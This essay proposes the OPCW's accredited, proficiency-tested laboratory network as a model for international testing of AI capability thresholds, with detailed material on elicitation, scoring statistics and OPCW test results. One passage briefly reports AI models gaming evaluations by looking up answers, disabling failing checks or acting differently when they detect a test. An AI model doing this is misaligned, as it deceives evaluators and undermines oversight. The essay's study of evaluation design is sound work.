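# Accredited laboratory networks with proficiency testing as a model for international AI evaluation

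## Why an AI agreement might need a network of approved evaluators

An accredited laboratory network is a group of laboratories in different countries that analyse samples for an international organisation and must keep proving their competence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning those weapons, relies on one. So does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These are national laboratories, and the network is useful only if governments that distrust one another accept its findings. An international agreement that covered AI models according to what they can do would also need findings that such governments accept.

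### A limit that depends on a test

Suppose several states agree that extra rules apply to any AI model able to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. This is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which a rule begins to apply. A treaty could instead set a threshold on something easier to check, such as the amount of computing used to train the model, but that is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. A capability threshold requires someone to test the model, and the results determine whether the extra rules apply.

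The result of a test will usually disadvantage one side. If the model scores above the agreement's threshold, its developer's home state takes on obligations that a rival with a slightly weaker model avoids. If it scores below, the rival faces a model that it fears and that the agreement does not regulate. So the home state would like a low score and the rival would like a high one. The home state need not cheat to get its way, because a half-hearted test tends to produce a low score anyway. Neither state has much reason to believe an evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models and reports what they can do or tend to do) that the other picked.

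*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a related worry about military AI. States may hide poor results to protect their reputation, or stay out of joint measures to avoid revealing their capabilities. If an agreement sets a capability threshold, states would instead welcome weak results and be tempted to hide strong ones.

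Arms control has dealt with this sort of numerical limit before. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned nuclear tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from distant seismic readings, and the same explosion shakes the ground differently in different rock. *Time to Act* (Wallin and Reddie, 2023) recounts that the treaty's protocol therefore had the parties exchange technical data, including the geology of their testing areas. They added seismic monitoring and on-site inspection only in 1990, sixteen years after the limit was written into the treaty, to ease American ratification.

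Wallin and Reddie write mainly about military and other safety-critical AI, not about thresholds, but one of their arguments is still relevant. They argue that rivals can cooperate on testing because a method for evaluating a system reveals little about how to build one. This seems right for general methods, but the argument is weaker for the test questions themselves, because a model trained on the questions scores higher than it should, and a good test of chemical weapons knowledge may itself be dangerous.

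### What an AI evaluation consists of

In outline, an evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out good practice for the simplest kind of evaluation, in which software does the scoring. The network was formed in November 2024 and consists of nine countries and the European Union. Its members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China.

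The tasks may be multiple-choice questions or open-ended problems that a grader marks against a written scheme. They must be hard enough to separate strong models from weak ones, and numerous enough that a few odd items do not decide the outcome. Software called a harness presents the tasks, gives the model any tools and memory it may use, and records its answers. Two companies can host nominally the same model but offer materially different abilities, because one has compressed it or limited how much text it can take in. Answers also vary from run to run, even at the setting that should remove randomness.

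Evaluators also need to get a model to show its full ability, which is called elicitation. An evaluator may reword the instructions, allow the model more reasoning before it answers, or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse certain requests. The International Network's guide warns that without good elicitation an evaluator can badly underestimate or overestimate a model. Too little effort misses abilities that the model has, while the wrong kind of effort inflates the score, typically because the evaluator tunes the prompts on the same questions it then reports. The guide recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring, some 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent, which nobody looks at until the final run. Elicitation is the awkward part for a treaty, because the result depends partly on how hard the evaluator tried.

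Even after a model's answers have been collected, its score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. A model that solves each task in 30 per cent of its attempts has an average score of 30 per cent. Suppose it gets five attempts at each task. If one success is enough, a measure known as pass@5, it scores about 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). If at least three attempts must succeed, it scores about 16 per cent. All three scores correctly describe the same behaviour. For a threshold on hacking, one success in five may well be what matters, but the agreement would have to specify that measure.

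Results also vary by chance. With 200 tasks and a true success rate near 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about seven points either way. Two evaluators who draw their tasks from the same pool could report 46 and 54 per cent for the same model even if neither made a mistake. If the treaty's threshold were 50 per cent, they would disagree about whether it applied to that model.

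Testing laboratories in other fields face the same problem. Their international standard, ISO/IEC 17025, *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), defines a "decision rule" as a rule for how measurement uncertainty counts when a laboratory states that something meets a requirement. An AI agreement would need such a rule to settle whether obligations start only when the whole interval lies above 50 or as soon as part of it does. The first option favours the developer's home state, and the second favours its rivals. Running 2,000 tasks instead of 200 would narrow the interval to about two points on each side, but this would reduce only the error due to chance, not differences in elicitation or scoring.

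Models can also distort their own test results. Some exploit loopholes, such as looking up the answers online or disabling the checks that would have failed them, and some behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The International Network's guide does not explain how to interpret results. It also refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of agentic tests, in which a model uses tools to complete a long task, although a threshold on hacking would depend on those tests.

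### Four devices, four kinds of failure

A state that dislikes a laboratory's finding can object that the laboratory is incompetent, that it is careless and has just been lucky so far, that this particular sample was mixed up or tampered with, or that the laboratory used to be good but no longer is. The networks have a safeguard against each of these objections.

Accreditation is the safeguard against incompetence. It is a formal finding by an independent body that a laboratory is competent to perform specific tasks, usually under ISO/IEC 17025. The standard covers staff, equipment, methods, records and how the laboratory calculates uncertainty. It also requires impartiality. A laboratory may not let commercial, financial or other pressures compromise its work. It must keep looking for risks to its impartiality from its ownership, funding or staff's connections, and be able to show how it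 removes or reduces them. Much of the standard concerns how a laboratory is organized and run, and a well-run laboratory can still get wrong results.

In a proficiency test, laboratories analyse items whose content the organiser knows and they do not, and receive a score. A bare interlaboratory comparison checks only whether several laboratories agree when they measure the same or similar items, and they can agree and all be wrong. Repeating a proficiency test makes it harder to pass by luck, since a laboratory with an even chance of passing any one round has only a one in eight chance of passing three in a row. Carelessness is harder to catch, because a laboratory that knows it is being tested will take more care than usual. A double-blind test, in which the laboratory does not know it is being tested, avoids this problem if the organiser can disguise the test.

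An authentic sample, one from a real inspection or investigation, has no known correct result to check a laboratory's findings against. Inspectors therefore split the sample among several laboratories, and often the inspected state, so that an error or tampering at one laboratory shows up as a disagreement with the others. They can also send control samples with it, one spiked with known substances by the organiser and one clean, called the blank. If a laboratory misses an added substance or finds something in the blank, its result in that case is discredited. These checks don't help if somebody interfered with the material before the inspectors divided it, so they also need an unbroken record of who held the sample and when.

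The last device is loss of status. Without some such penalty, proficiency tests would be little more than practice. A laboratory can get worse after it is approved, as good analysts leave and instruments age, and its certificate won't show the decline. The OPCW uses the term "designation" for approving a laboratory to analyse its samples, and it requires laboratories to keep passing its proficiency tests. According to OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, a laboratory that performs unsuccessfully may have its designation suspended or withdrawn, after which it gets no authentic samples.

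### Who checks the checkers

Anyone relying on an accreditation certificate still needs to know whether the body that issued it is competent. Several linked arrangements address that question, most of them developed to serve trade.

Laboratories form the lowest tier of the network. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17025, applies to any organisation, of any size, that carries out testing, calibration or sampling. Its definition of a laboratory does not mention chemistry or physical material, so read literally it would cover an AI evaluator. It also covers government laboratories, so a state can own a laboratory that meets the standard. A national accreditation body assesses the laboratory and issues the certificate. Organisers of proficiency tests have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17043, which sets requirements for their competence and impartiality. The current edition dates from 2023, and the OPCW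 runs its proficiency tests under accreditation to the standard.

Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another. APAC (2019), the Asia-Pacific group of these bodies, defines peer evaluation as a structured evaluation of one accreditation body by representatives of others. The regional groups are also peer-evaluated. The European group is evaluated every four years, according to European Accreditation's *Global ACI Recognition*.

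On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated became the single body at the top of the international accreditation system (Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations*, 2026). It replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum, which covered most kinds of certification. The new body is a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand and has been called Global ACI since April 2026. Under its central instrument, the Multilateral Recognition Arrangement, accreditation bodies recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent (Global ACI, 2026). In January 2026 it had 126 accreditation bodies as full members, and the arrangement covered eleven fields, including testing laboratories and organisers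 of proficiency tests. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) puts the number of accredited testing and calibration laboratories at more than 70,000 on its page *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*.

The changeover is still going on. By mid-April 2026, most but not all of the former members had moved across. The new mark that laboratories are to print on their reports was on hold in August pending trademark registration, according to NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026), a notice from the Australian accreditation body. Recognition continues in the meantime, and the old marks remain valid.

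This system is relevant to an AI agreement because it has included accreditation bodies from countries whose governments are on very bad terms, all working within one system for judging whether a laboratory is competent. ILAC's list of signatories to the predecessor arrangement shows that accreditation bodies from the United States and China both signed for testing laboratories on 2 November 2000. The list also includes bodies from Russia and Ukraine, and from Iran and Israel. The stakes are usually commercial, however, such as whether a shipment must be tested again at the border. The signatories also vouch only for each other's accreditation programmes, a much smaller commitment than promising to accept a particular result about their own weapons or AI models. That larger commitment comes from having laboratories designated by an organisation that the states have set up for the purpose.

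A treaty could invoke the accreditation chain in a single sentence. Global ACI's *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), a letter to regulators, offers a model clause that requires results to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". Defining the scope would be most of the work. Laboratories are accredited for specific tasks, so someone would first have to describe the AI tests closely enough for an assessor to judge whether an evaluator performs them properly.

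### What kinds of evidence there are

Whether these devices would work on AI models is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is very uneven. The written rules of the existing networks set out what a laboratory must do and what should happen when it fails, but not how often laboratories comply or how often those consequences follow. Proficiency-test scores show how often serious laboratories err, though on items that an organiser prepared and usually when the laboratory knows it is being tested. Disputed cases are few and politically messy, but they are the only evidence of whether a state accepts a finding that goes against it. The history of the laboratories that test athletes for doping can show whether a supervising body takes status away even when that is expensive or embarrassing.

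Comparisons in which several evaluators test the same AI model can measure how much their results differ, but they cannot establish who was right without a known correct answer. Researchers can provide one in controlled experiments by deliberately training a trait into a model and seeing whether evaluators find it. It remains unclear how closely a planted trait resembles one that arose by itself. Institutional analysis, which examines incentives, powers and design, can find weaknesses in a proposed network before anyone builds it, but it cannot establish that governments would keep to the design once a result went against them.

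## What the rules of the OPCW laboratory network require

The OPCW network is based on paragraphs 52 to 58 in Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which deal with samples. Inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible, using approved equipment they bring with them. If the inspection team thinks it necessary, it sends samples to laboratories that the OPCW has designated, and at least two of those must analyse them.

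Paragraph 56 makes the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), responsible for all this. The Director-General must set strict procedures for handling samples, certify the laboratories, oversee their quality control, and choose which of them work on a particular investigation. The annex leaves open how good a laboratory has to be. The member states settled that in a series of decisions, most of them made on 22 May 1997 at the first session of the Conference of the States Parties, the assembly of all members.

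### Conditions of designation

*Criteria for the Designation of Laboratories by the OPCW* (OPCW, 1997) requires a laboratory to have a recognised quality-assurance system, accreditation for the tasks it wants to perform, and regular success in proficiency tests. The accreditation has to cover chemical warfare agents and related compounds. A companion decision, *Criteria for the Conduct of OPCW/PTS Proficiency Testing* (OPCW, 1997), requires a laboratory to have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and to have succeeded in its last three in a row. A later note (OPCW, 1998) defines success in those three tests as three A's, or two A's and one B.

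The Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, later adopted guidelines on how laboratories keep and lose their status (EC-XX/DEC.3, 28 June 2000). The Secretariat had sent participants a draft evaluation of the sixth official test in March of that year, but it waited for the Council's decision before issuing the final report (OPCW, 2000).

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) still applies the same conditions, although the network has grown. The OPCW designated its first seven laboratories in 1998. Its *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Samples* (2000) lists 13, and the March 2026 list has 29 laboratories from 24 countries, with four of the laboratories suspended. The 2026 list includes American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories.

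### How a laboratory earns an A

Under the OPCW's *Proficiency Testing Leading to Certification of Designated Laboratories* (1997), laboratories from any member state may enter the tests, and the laboratory or its government pays for the analysis. The Secretariat sends out coded samples containing treaty-relevant chemicals at 1 to 10 parts per million or more. *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Gregg, 2014), a talk by the then head of the OPCW's own laboratory, compares one part per million to about four drops of ink in a 200-litre barrel. The Secretariat also tells participants the purpose and scenario of the test, so the test is not double-blind.

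The OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997) give a laboratory 15 days to report. The laboratory must identify each chemical with at least two different techniques that agree, attach the supporting data and describe its methods. It need not report how much of a chemical is present, since verification is mainly about whether the chemical is there. A laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies correctly and loses one for each it misses. If the organiser has added five chemicals, the ratings are as follows.

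| Result with five added chemicals | Score | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finds all five | 5 | A |
| Finds four | 3 | B |
| Finds three | 1 | C |
| Finds two or fewer | −1 or lower | D |
| Reports a chemical that was not there | none | Failure |

A laboratory drops a grade if it misses one chemical, but fails the whole test if it reports a chemical that was not in the sample and could not have formed in it. According to a poster from the OPCW Laboratory, false positives are such a concern because wrongly reporting a banned chemical has far-reaching political consequences. AI evaluation might need a different balance, because evaluators are more likely to miss an ability than to report one the model lacks, and the OPCW's scoring would penalize a miss only lightly.

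The requirement of two A's and a B is strict, because it allows only one missed chemical in three tests. Suppose each test has five chemicals and a laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. Its chance of missing at most one of the 15 is 0.95¹⁵ + 15 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁴, or about 83 per cent. A laboratory that finds 99 per cent of chemicals would almost always qualify, and one that finds 90 per cent would qualify only 55 per cent of the time. So the rule separates excellent laboratories from good ones, but luck plays some part for those in between.

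Members of the network also help to set and mark the tests. Under the 1997 rules, the Secretariat may have a laboratory prepare the samples or evaluate the results. That laboratory cannot take the test in the same round, but it gets an A if its work meets the requirements. It can count only one such A among its last three tests. To guard against favours among colleagues, the rules make the Secretariat responsible for the evaluation, call for open and transparent relations between the laboratories involved, and give participants at least a week to comment on their preliminary ratings. The results of laboratories that seek designation go to all member states, so a government can look up how a rival's laboratory performed. A laboratory that only wants to practise gets its results in confidence.

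### Suspension, withdrawal and the way back

The OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015) restate the 2000 guidelines' rule that, to keep its designation, a laboratory must take part in a proficiency test each year or help to prepare or evaluate one. Since the OPCW has recently held two tests a year, a laboratory can skip every other test and still have taken part in three of the last five.

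The fullest list of grounds for suspension and withdrawal is in the OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015), which applies to blood, urine and tissue, and which the Conference described as in line with the 2000 guidelines. A laboratory loses its designation if it

- reports a false positive in a test,
- gets the control samples wrong in a real case,
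- misses the yearly test,
- loses the relevant accreditation, or
- fails to recover while under suspension.

A laboratory also loses its designation for collusion or falsified results. A C or a D leads only to suspension, as do B's in both of the last two tests. A laboratory whose report is late or reveals confidential information fails the test but does not lose its designation.

A suspended laboratory gets no authentic samples but can still do other work for the OPCW. *Scope of Activities of Designated Laboratories* (1997) lists developing analytical methods, recording reference data, preparing reference compounds and training inspectors. A laboratory may also prepare samples for the proficiency tests if it meets the Secretariat's requirements. This work keeps its staff in practice and lets the OPCW keep using their expertise after one bad result.

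After any error, the laboratory must send the Secretariat a report on the cause and the remedy before it may take part in the next test. A single C stays among a laboratory's last three results until it has taken three more tests, so regaining full status takes about a year and a half, even with two tests a year and no further mistakes.

### From the site to the laboratory

At an industrial plant, the inspectors choose what to sample and watch the plant's own staff take the sample. The inspectors may take it themselves if the state has agreed beforehand. In investigations of an alleged attack, inspectors collect the samples, according to Gregg. The amounts are small, usually 250 grams of soil, 250 millilitres of water or 2.5 millilitres of a highly toxic liquid.

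The team then divides the sample into eight parts. According to the OPCW Laboratory's poster, one goes to the inspected state as a reference, two are for analysis on site, and the team keeps five in case it needs outside laboratories. The state can analyze its part and use the results to challenge a finding. Two laboratories need fewer than five parts, so there is material left if their results conflict. The treaty's paragraphs on samples contain no rule for resolving such a conflict.

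On site, inspectors mainly use gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture into its components and records a pattern that helps identify each one. They compare these patterns with an OPCW database of about 5,000 compounds. Companies often worry about trade secrets, so the software can run in a restricted mode that shows inspectors only the chemicals relevant to the inspection. The poster lists this as a limitation of the method because chemists may then be unable to fully identify what is in the sample.

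If the team leader recommends off-site analysis and the Director-General agrees, the reserved parts go under seal to the OPCW's laboratory in the Netherlands. A chart by Havva Atas, head of Türkiye's designated laboratory, labels the next step "recoding and distribution". The authentic sample gets a new code and is sent with a control sample and a blank to at least two designated laboratories. Those laboratories return any unused material and report their results to the Secretariat, which combines them.

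When a United Nations mission investigated the sarin attack in Syria in August 2013, it did not divide or analyse the samples in the country. According to Gregg, the OPCW Laboratory divided them after they arrived, then sent environmental samples to two designated laboratories and biomedical samples to two others. Preliminary reports were in by 10 September, eight days after the first samples went out. Because the samples were divided so late, their integrity depended on the custody record alone for more of the journey.

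### A trial run in 2003

In early 2003 the OPCW tested the whole route with an invented case (*Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise*, 2003). A laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid to serve as the authentic sample. On 24 January the leader of the exercise team faxed the Director-General for permission to send it, and described the liquid over a secure line to the OPCW Laboratory so that the chemists there could make a control sample and a blank that looked exactly like it. They spiked the control with a scheduled chemical (one the treaty lists) and analysed the blank in advance to confirm that it contained none.

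The team leader split the liquid, sealed the vials and packed them in a container. No carrier was available to the Netherlands, so the container flew to Luxembourg and went on by road with an escort, reaching the laboratory at 00:30 on 30 January. In the morning staff checked the seals and weights of five vials, took three for dispatch and put the other two back in a secure archive. They packed three containers, each with one authentic vial, one control and one blank. A confidentiality officer was present throughout. Five days after dispatch, the staff analysed a control and a blank again, which would have revealed any change in the material itself.

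A receiving laboratory thus had three similar vials and no label showing which one mattered. It might guess that a vial was the blank, but only after analysing it and finding nothing.

The three laboratories were the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in Britain, Protechnik in South Africa and Lawrence Livermore in the United States. Bad weather held up the British shipment overnight at a port, and a missing airport clearance delayed the American one by three days. Any airline or individual pilot may refuse to carry such samples. The OPCW reported that all three laboratories met the deadline of 14 days from receipt, but its own chronology shows that the British report reached the Director-General after 18 days and the South African one after 17. Perhaps the laboratories sent their results on time and the full reports followed by hand.

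All three laboratories found the chemical in the control sample, and none reported anything in the blank. In the authentic sample, all three found the same scheduled chemical, but one also found a second after greatly concentrating the liquid. The organisers had set a minimum concentration for reporting, similar to the level in the proficiency tests. That minimum could matter a lot in a real dispute, because without it a result that one laboratory obtained through extra effort would seem to contradict the results of the other two. AI evaluators would need a comparable rule if they differ in how much effort they put into testing a model.

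The exercise also revealed gaps. The OPCW Laboratory would need guards around the clock whenever it held authentic samples. The OPCW had yet to conclude secrecy agreements with its designated laboratories, nearly five years after approving the first of these laboratories. The report also recommended making proficiency tests more like real cases by using unmarked vials to represent the authentic sample, the control and the blank. Because the participants knew this was an exercise, the clean results are good evidence that the route can work but weaker evidence of how laboratories perform outside an announced exercise.

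### Who did the analysis

The Secretariat includes the laboratories' results in its final inspection report, along with details of their equipment and methods. The inspected state receives the report and can have its comments attached. The OPCW never tells the public which laboratories did the work, and all designated laboratories operate under confidentiality agreements. In 2018, Russia named a laboratory involved in the Salisbury poisoning case, a disclosure that The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact* describes as unprecedented.

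This secrecy makes it harder for a government to put pressure on a laboratory during a case, but it also requires outsiders to take more on trust. The treaty requires two designated laboratories, but paragraph 57 does not require them to be in different countries and does not exclude a laboratory from the state that made the accusation. The 1997 decisions call only for the widest possible geographical diversity in the network as a whole. Outsiders who cannot find out which laboratories the Director-General picked must therefore trust either every laboratory on the list or the Director-General.

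### Credit for real cases

A laboratory that is busy with authentic samples may have little time for the yearly test. The 2015 guidelines acknowledge this burden and, since 1 January 2016, have allowed work on authentic samples to replace a test. The Secretariat first checks whether the laboratory correctly identified the chemicals in the control samples. It then considers whether the analysis and report met the standard of a proficiency test, and whether the case took at least as much work as a test. If satisfied, the Secretariat may give the laboratory an A for the next official test.

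The grade depends mostly on the control samples, because the Secretariat can mark only those results as right or wrong. A control may be easier than a full test; the one in the 2003 exercise contained a single added chemical. But the laboratory did the work under the conditions that matter, which no proficiency test can fully reproduce. The guidelines do not limit how often a laboratory may earn an A in this way, whereas it can count an A for helping with the tests only once in three.

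As a side effect, the rule also reduces secrecy, because the OPCW requires the test report to state that the laboratory received its A for analysing authentic samples. Readers can then work out that the laboratory recently took part in a real case, though not which one.

### Biomedical samples and new laboratories

Laboratories need a separate designation for biomedical samples, available since 2016, because the chemistry is much harder. The body breaks down a nerve agent, so a laboratory usually has to look for traces of what the agent turned into or reacted with. Gregg puts typical concentrations below 5 parts per billion, at least 200 times lower than the one part per million expected in environmental samples. At that level a laboratory cannot survey everything in the sample and has to search for particular substances.

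The conditions are somewhat looser than for environmental samples, probably because the scheme was new and the Secretariat planned only one test a year. A laboratory needs two A's, or an A and a B, in its last two tests. After the first test, the Director-General could provisionally designate laboratories that had scored an A. The OPCW also chose to accept unaccredited methods until further notice, as long as the laboratory was accredited for handling and documenting samples. An AI network would probably have to start the same way. The two designations are independent, so a laboratory can lose one and keep the other.

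Newcomers usually begin with the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, an easier exercise that prepares them for the official tests. The OPCW also runs a twinning programme in which aspiring laboratories exchange staff with a partner for hands-on training. This help also has a political use, because strict tests favour countries that already have good laboratories, and a network confined to those countries would have a harder time persuading the rest.

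### What the documents leave open

Much of this system depends on officials' judgement. A laboratory that does badly in a test "may" face suspension or withdrawal, the Secretariat "may" award an A for real work, and the Director-General takes the conditions of designation "into account". The texts do not show how officials have used this discretion, or whether they would be as strict with a powerful member's laboratory as with any other.

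Written rules alone cannot show whether they work. The treaty required the Director-General from the beginning to protect the confidentiality of samples, yet the secrecy agreements were still missing in 2003.

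## What OPCW proficiency-test scores show

The OPCW names each laboratory when it publishes the results of its official tests, so outsiders can check how often serious laboratories make mistakes and whether the OPCW suspends the ones that fail.

### How a test is made and marked

The OPCW runs two environmental tests a year, one starting in spring and the other in October. Designated laboratories volunteer to prepare the samples and help evaluate the reports. When the OPCW (2025) published its schedule for 2026 and 2027, no laboratory had yet volunteered for either job in the April 2027 test.

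Atas explains that each participant receives two sets of three samples, for example one set of soil and one of an organic liquid. Each set has a sample that represents the authentic one, a blank and a control. The samples also come with a fictional scenario. In the 48th test, in October 2020, two people had been poisoned through the skin, and the samples were hand sanitiser and body oil. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California had to find six chemicals that were present only in traces. This was difficult because the glycerin in the sanitiser and the oleic acid in the oil behaved much like some of them, according to *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, a Forensic Magazine article supplied by Livermore.

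After 15 days the reports go to the evaluators. The OPCW has updated its marking instructions many times, but an early version, *Revised Standard Operating Procedure for Evaluation of the Results* (1998), shows how strict it meant the marking to be. The Secretariat replaces the laboratories' names with codes, and participants must avoid anything that would identify them, such as writing in a language other than English. Evaluators may consider only what is in the report. The previous version let them send questions to the laboratories through the Secretariat, but the 1998 revision ended that, so a laboratory that forgets to attach a chart cannot supply it later.

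The same document sets out what counts as proof. Two kinds of gas chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument count as one technique. In gas chromatography, a chemical's signal must be more than five times as strong as the background noise and appear within 20 seconds of when a pure reference sample appears. The laboratory must also show that the chemical is absent from the blank. It can fail even for naming a chemical that is in the sample. Evaluators treat the answer as a false positive if the chemical is only a minor impurity and the laboratory named it because it misread the data for the chemical that the organiser had added.

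The Secretariat then discusses a draft evaluation at a meeting with the participants, who have two weeks to comment. In the 58th test, the samples were due to go out on 24 October 2025, the meeting took place on 10 February 2026, and the results appeared on 19 March.

### The 58th test

When a test has seven added chemicals, a laboratory earns an A for finding all of them, a B for six, a C for four or five, and a D for three or fewer. The OPCW now gives an F for a false positive and an F with an asterisk for a late report.

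According to the OPCW (2026), all 25 regular participants in the 58th test reported on time. They earned 12 A's, 8 B's, 3 C's and 2 D's, with no false positives. The South Korean laboratory that prepared the samples and the Spanish laboratory that helped evaluate the reports each received an A for that work. Five more laboratories took part on a trial basis, so the OPCW publishes their results but does not rate them.

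Two Chinese laboratories, two Russian ones, an Iranian one and Livermore all got full marks on the same samples and the same scale. These countries also mark each other's work. The 56th test used samples from Porton Down, the British government's defence laboratory, and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the reports. The OPCW (2025) lists both Russian laboratories and a Chinese one among the seven that found everything. A Chinese military laboratory evaluated the 48th test, in which Livermore earned an A. The OPCW has scheduled another Chinese laboratory to evaluate the 59th test and Livermore to evaluate the 60th, whose samples are due to go out on 16 October 2026.

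Governments on very bad terms let each other's chemists grade their laboratories. Coding the reports helps, as does the organiser knowing the right answers. A low grade is embarrassing and may lead to a laboratory losing its status, but it isn't an accusation against a state.

### Right answers without proof

In the 58th OPCW proficiency test, the Hungarian army's chemical laboratory named all seven chemicals, but the evaluators judged its supporting data insufficient for every one. The OPCW treats a chemical reported without enough proof as missed, so the laboratory scored zero and got a D.

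Hungary is the extreme case of a common problem. Seven chemicals and 25 laboratories make 175 possible identifications. The entries in the OPCW's results table add up to 170 identifications reported and 147 credited. Of the 28 that earned no credit, only five were chemicals that a laboratory had failed to report. The other 23 were correct answers that the evaluators considered inadequately supported.

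This strictness makes sense because the report in a real case has to convince a government that would like it to be wrong, and a correct chemical name with weak data won't do that. The rule seems worth copying for AI. An evaluator that said a model could break into protected networks, but couldn't produce records that let others check the claim, would deserve little credit even if the claim was true.

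### One hard chemical can sink many laboratories

Laboratories did much better in the 58th test than in the two before it. The table covers regular participants only, and its last two rows are calculated from the OPCW's results for laboratories that reported on time.

| | 56th test (October 2024 to March 2025) | 57th test (April to August 2025) | 58th test (October 2025 to March 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
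| Added chemicals | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Regular participants | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| A | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F, including late reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Chemicals reported | 83% | 79% | 97% |
| Chemicals credited | 71% | 67% | 84% |

Some of the difference comes from who took part. Seven of the 17 regular participants in the 57th test were on the list of designated laboratories in March 2026, compared with 14 of the 25 in the 58th. Designated laboratories usually do better. In the 58th test, 11 of the 14 got an A and the other three got a B, while only one of the remaining 11 participants got an A.

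Scores also depend heavily on which chemicals are in the test. In the 56th test, 16 of the 23 laboratories that reported on time missed the same substance, a member of the ethanimidamide family. The other seven found it, and they were the only ones to get an A. All but one of the 23 reported thiodiglycol, a breakdown product of mustard gas that appeared in all three tests. The 57th test also included an ethanimidamide, and at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time missed it, according to the OPCW's (2025) table.

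Seven laboratories missed the ethanimidamide in both the 56th and 57th tests, although each had to explain its first mistake before entering the second test. Requiring an explanation evidently did not ensure that they fixed the problem, but they had little time to do so. The draft evaluation of the 56th test came up for discussion in February 2025, and the 57th test began in April.

The results are more encouraging over a longer period. Of the nine laboratories that were regular participants in all three tests, eight ended with a better grade than they started with. Slovakia's went from C to B to A. Nigeria's went from D to C to B, largely because it learned to document its findings. It got credit for one of the six chemicals it reported in the 56th test and for six of seven in the 58th. The feedback probably helped, but the 58th test contained no ethanimidamide and may have been easier.

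The 57th test also shows how severely the scoring penalizes false positives. Algeria's laboratory correctly identified six of the seven chemicals, which would normally earn a B, but it received an F because it also reported one that was not there.

### Who is suspended

The OPCW's status note of 23 March 2026 does not identify the four suspended laboratories among the 29 designated, but it lists every laboratory's recent ratings. Exactly four fall short of the required three A's, or two A's and a B: one of India's two laboratories (the Centre for Analysis of Chemical Toxins), Japan's, Poland's and Romania's.

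| Laboratory | Last three ratings, oldest first |
| --- | --- |
| India, Centre for Analysis of Chemical Toxins | C, C, B |
| Japan, Chemical School | C, C, B |
| Poland, Chemical Laboratory | A, A, C |
| Romania, Chemical Analysis Laboratory | D, C, B |

These are almost certainly the suspended laboratories. If so, the OPCW is applying its rule as written, even to a country as large as India. The American, Russian and Chinese laboratories all met the standard, so it remains unknown whether the OPCW would suspend one of them.

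To regain full status, the Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories would each need an A in both the 59th and 60th tests, which can't happen before early 2027. Poland's laboratory needs three more tests to clear the C from its record, so it has to wait until the summer of 2027. It found all seven chemicals when it took the 58th test on a trial basis, but that result doesn't count.

Algeria's laboratory is no longer on the list. It was there in August 2024, when the OPCW counted 30 designated laboratories in 25 states, with one suspended. The OPCW gives no reason in its status notes, but the likely reason is the laboratory's F in the 57th test, since a laboratory can lose its designation for reporting a false positive. South Africa's Protechnik, which performed well in the 2003 exercise, is not on either list.

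### The A's with a footnote

Some A's in the ratings tables are marked with a small "1". According to the August 2024 note, a laboratory with this mark did not take that test but received the A for its work on authentic samples, under the 2015 guidelines.

These ratings make up 16 of the 89 ratings in the March 2026 table and belong to 12 laboratories. Six are for the 56th test and went to laboratories in China, Finland, France, Iran, the Netherlands and the United States. The OPCW had therefore recently sent authentic samples to Chinese, Iranian and American laboratories and was satisfied with their work. The table doesn't show whether any of these laboratories worked on the same case.

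For the French and Dutch laboratories, two of the last three ratings are A's for authentic work. Each has only one ordinary A from the last six tests, earned in 2023. Real work is arguably a better check than a test, but an ordinary result comes with a public count of the chemicals found and missed, while an A for authentic work rests on the Secretariat's private judgement. The published evaluations of the 56th, 57th and 58th tests don't mention these A's, although the OPCW's guidelines call for it, so readers have to look for them in the status table.

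### What it takes to keep passing

The three-test rule is harder to meet with seven chemicals per test than with five. The following is a rough calculation, not an OPCW figure, and again assumes independent errors. If a laboratory has a chance p of getting credit for each of the 21 chemicals, its chance of qualifying is

p²¹ + 21 × (1 − p) × p²⁰.

A laboratory also has to stay qualified. If it takes one test a year for ten years, every run of three consecutive tests has to meet the rule. The last column gives the chance that every run does.

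| Chance of getting each chemical right | Meets the rule over three tests | Never falls short in ten yearly tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 36% | 2% |
| 95% | 72% | 26% |
| 99% | 98% | 92% |

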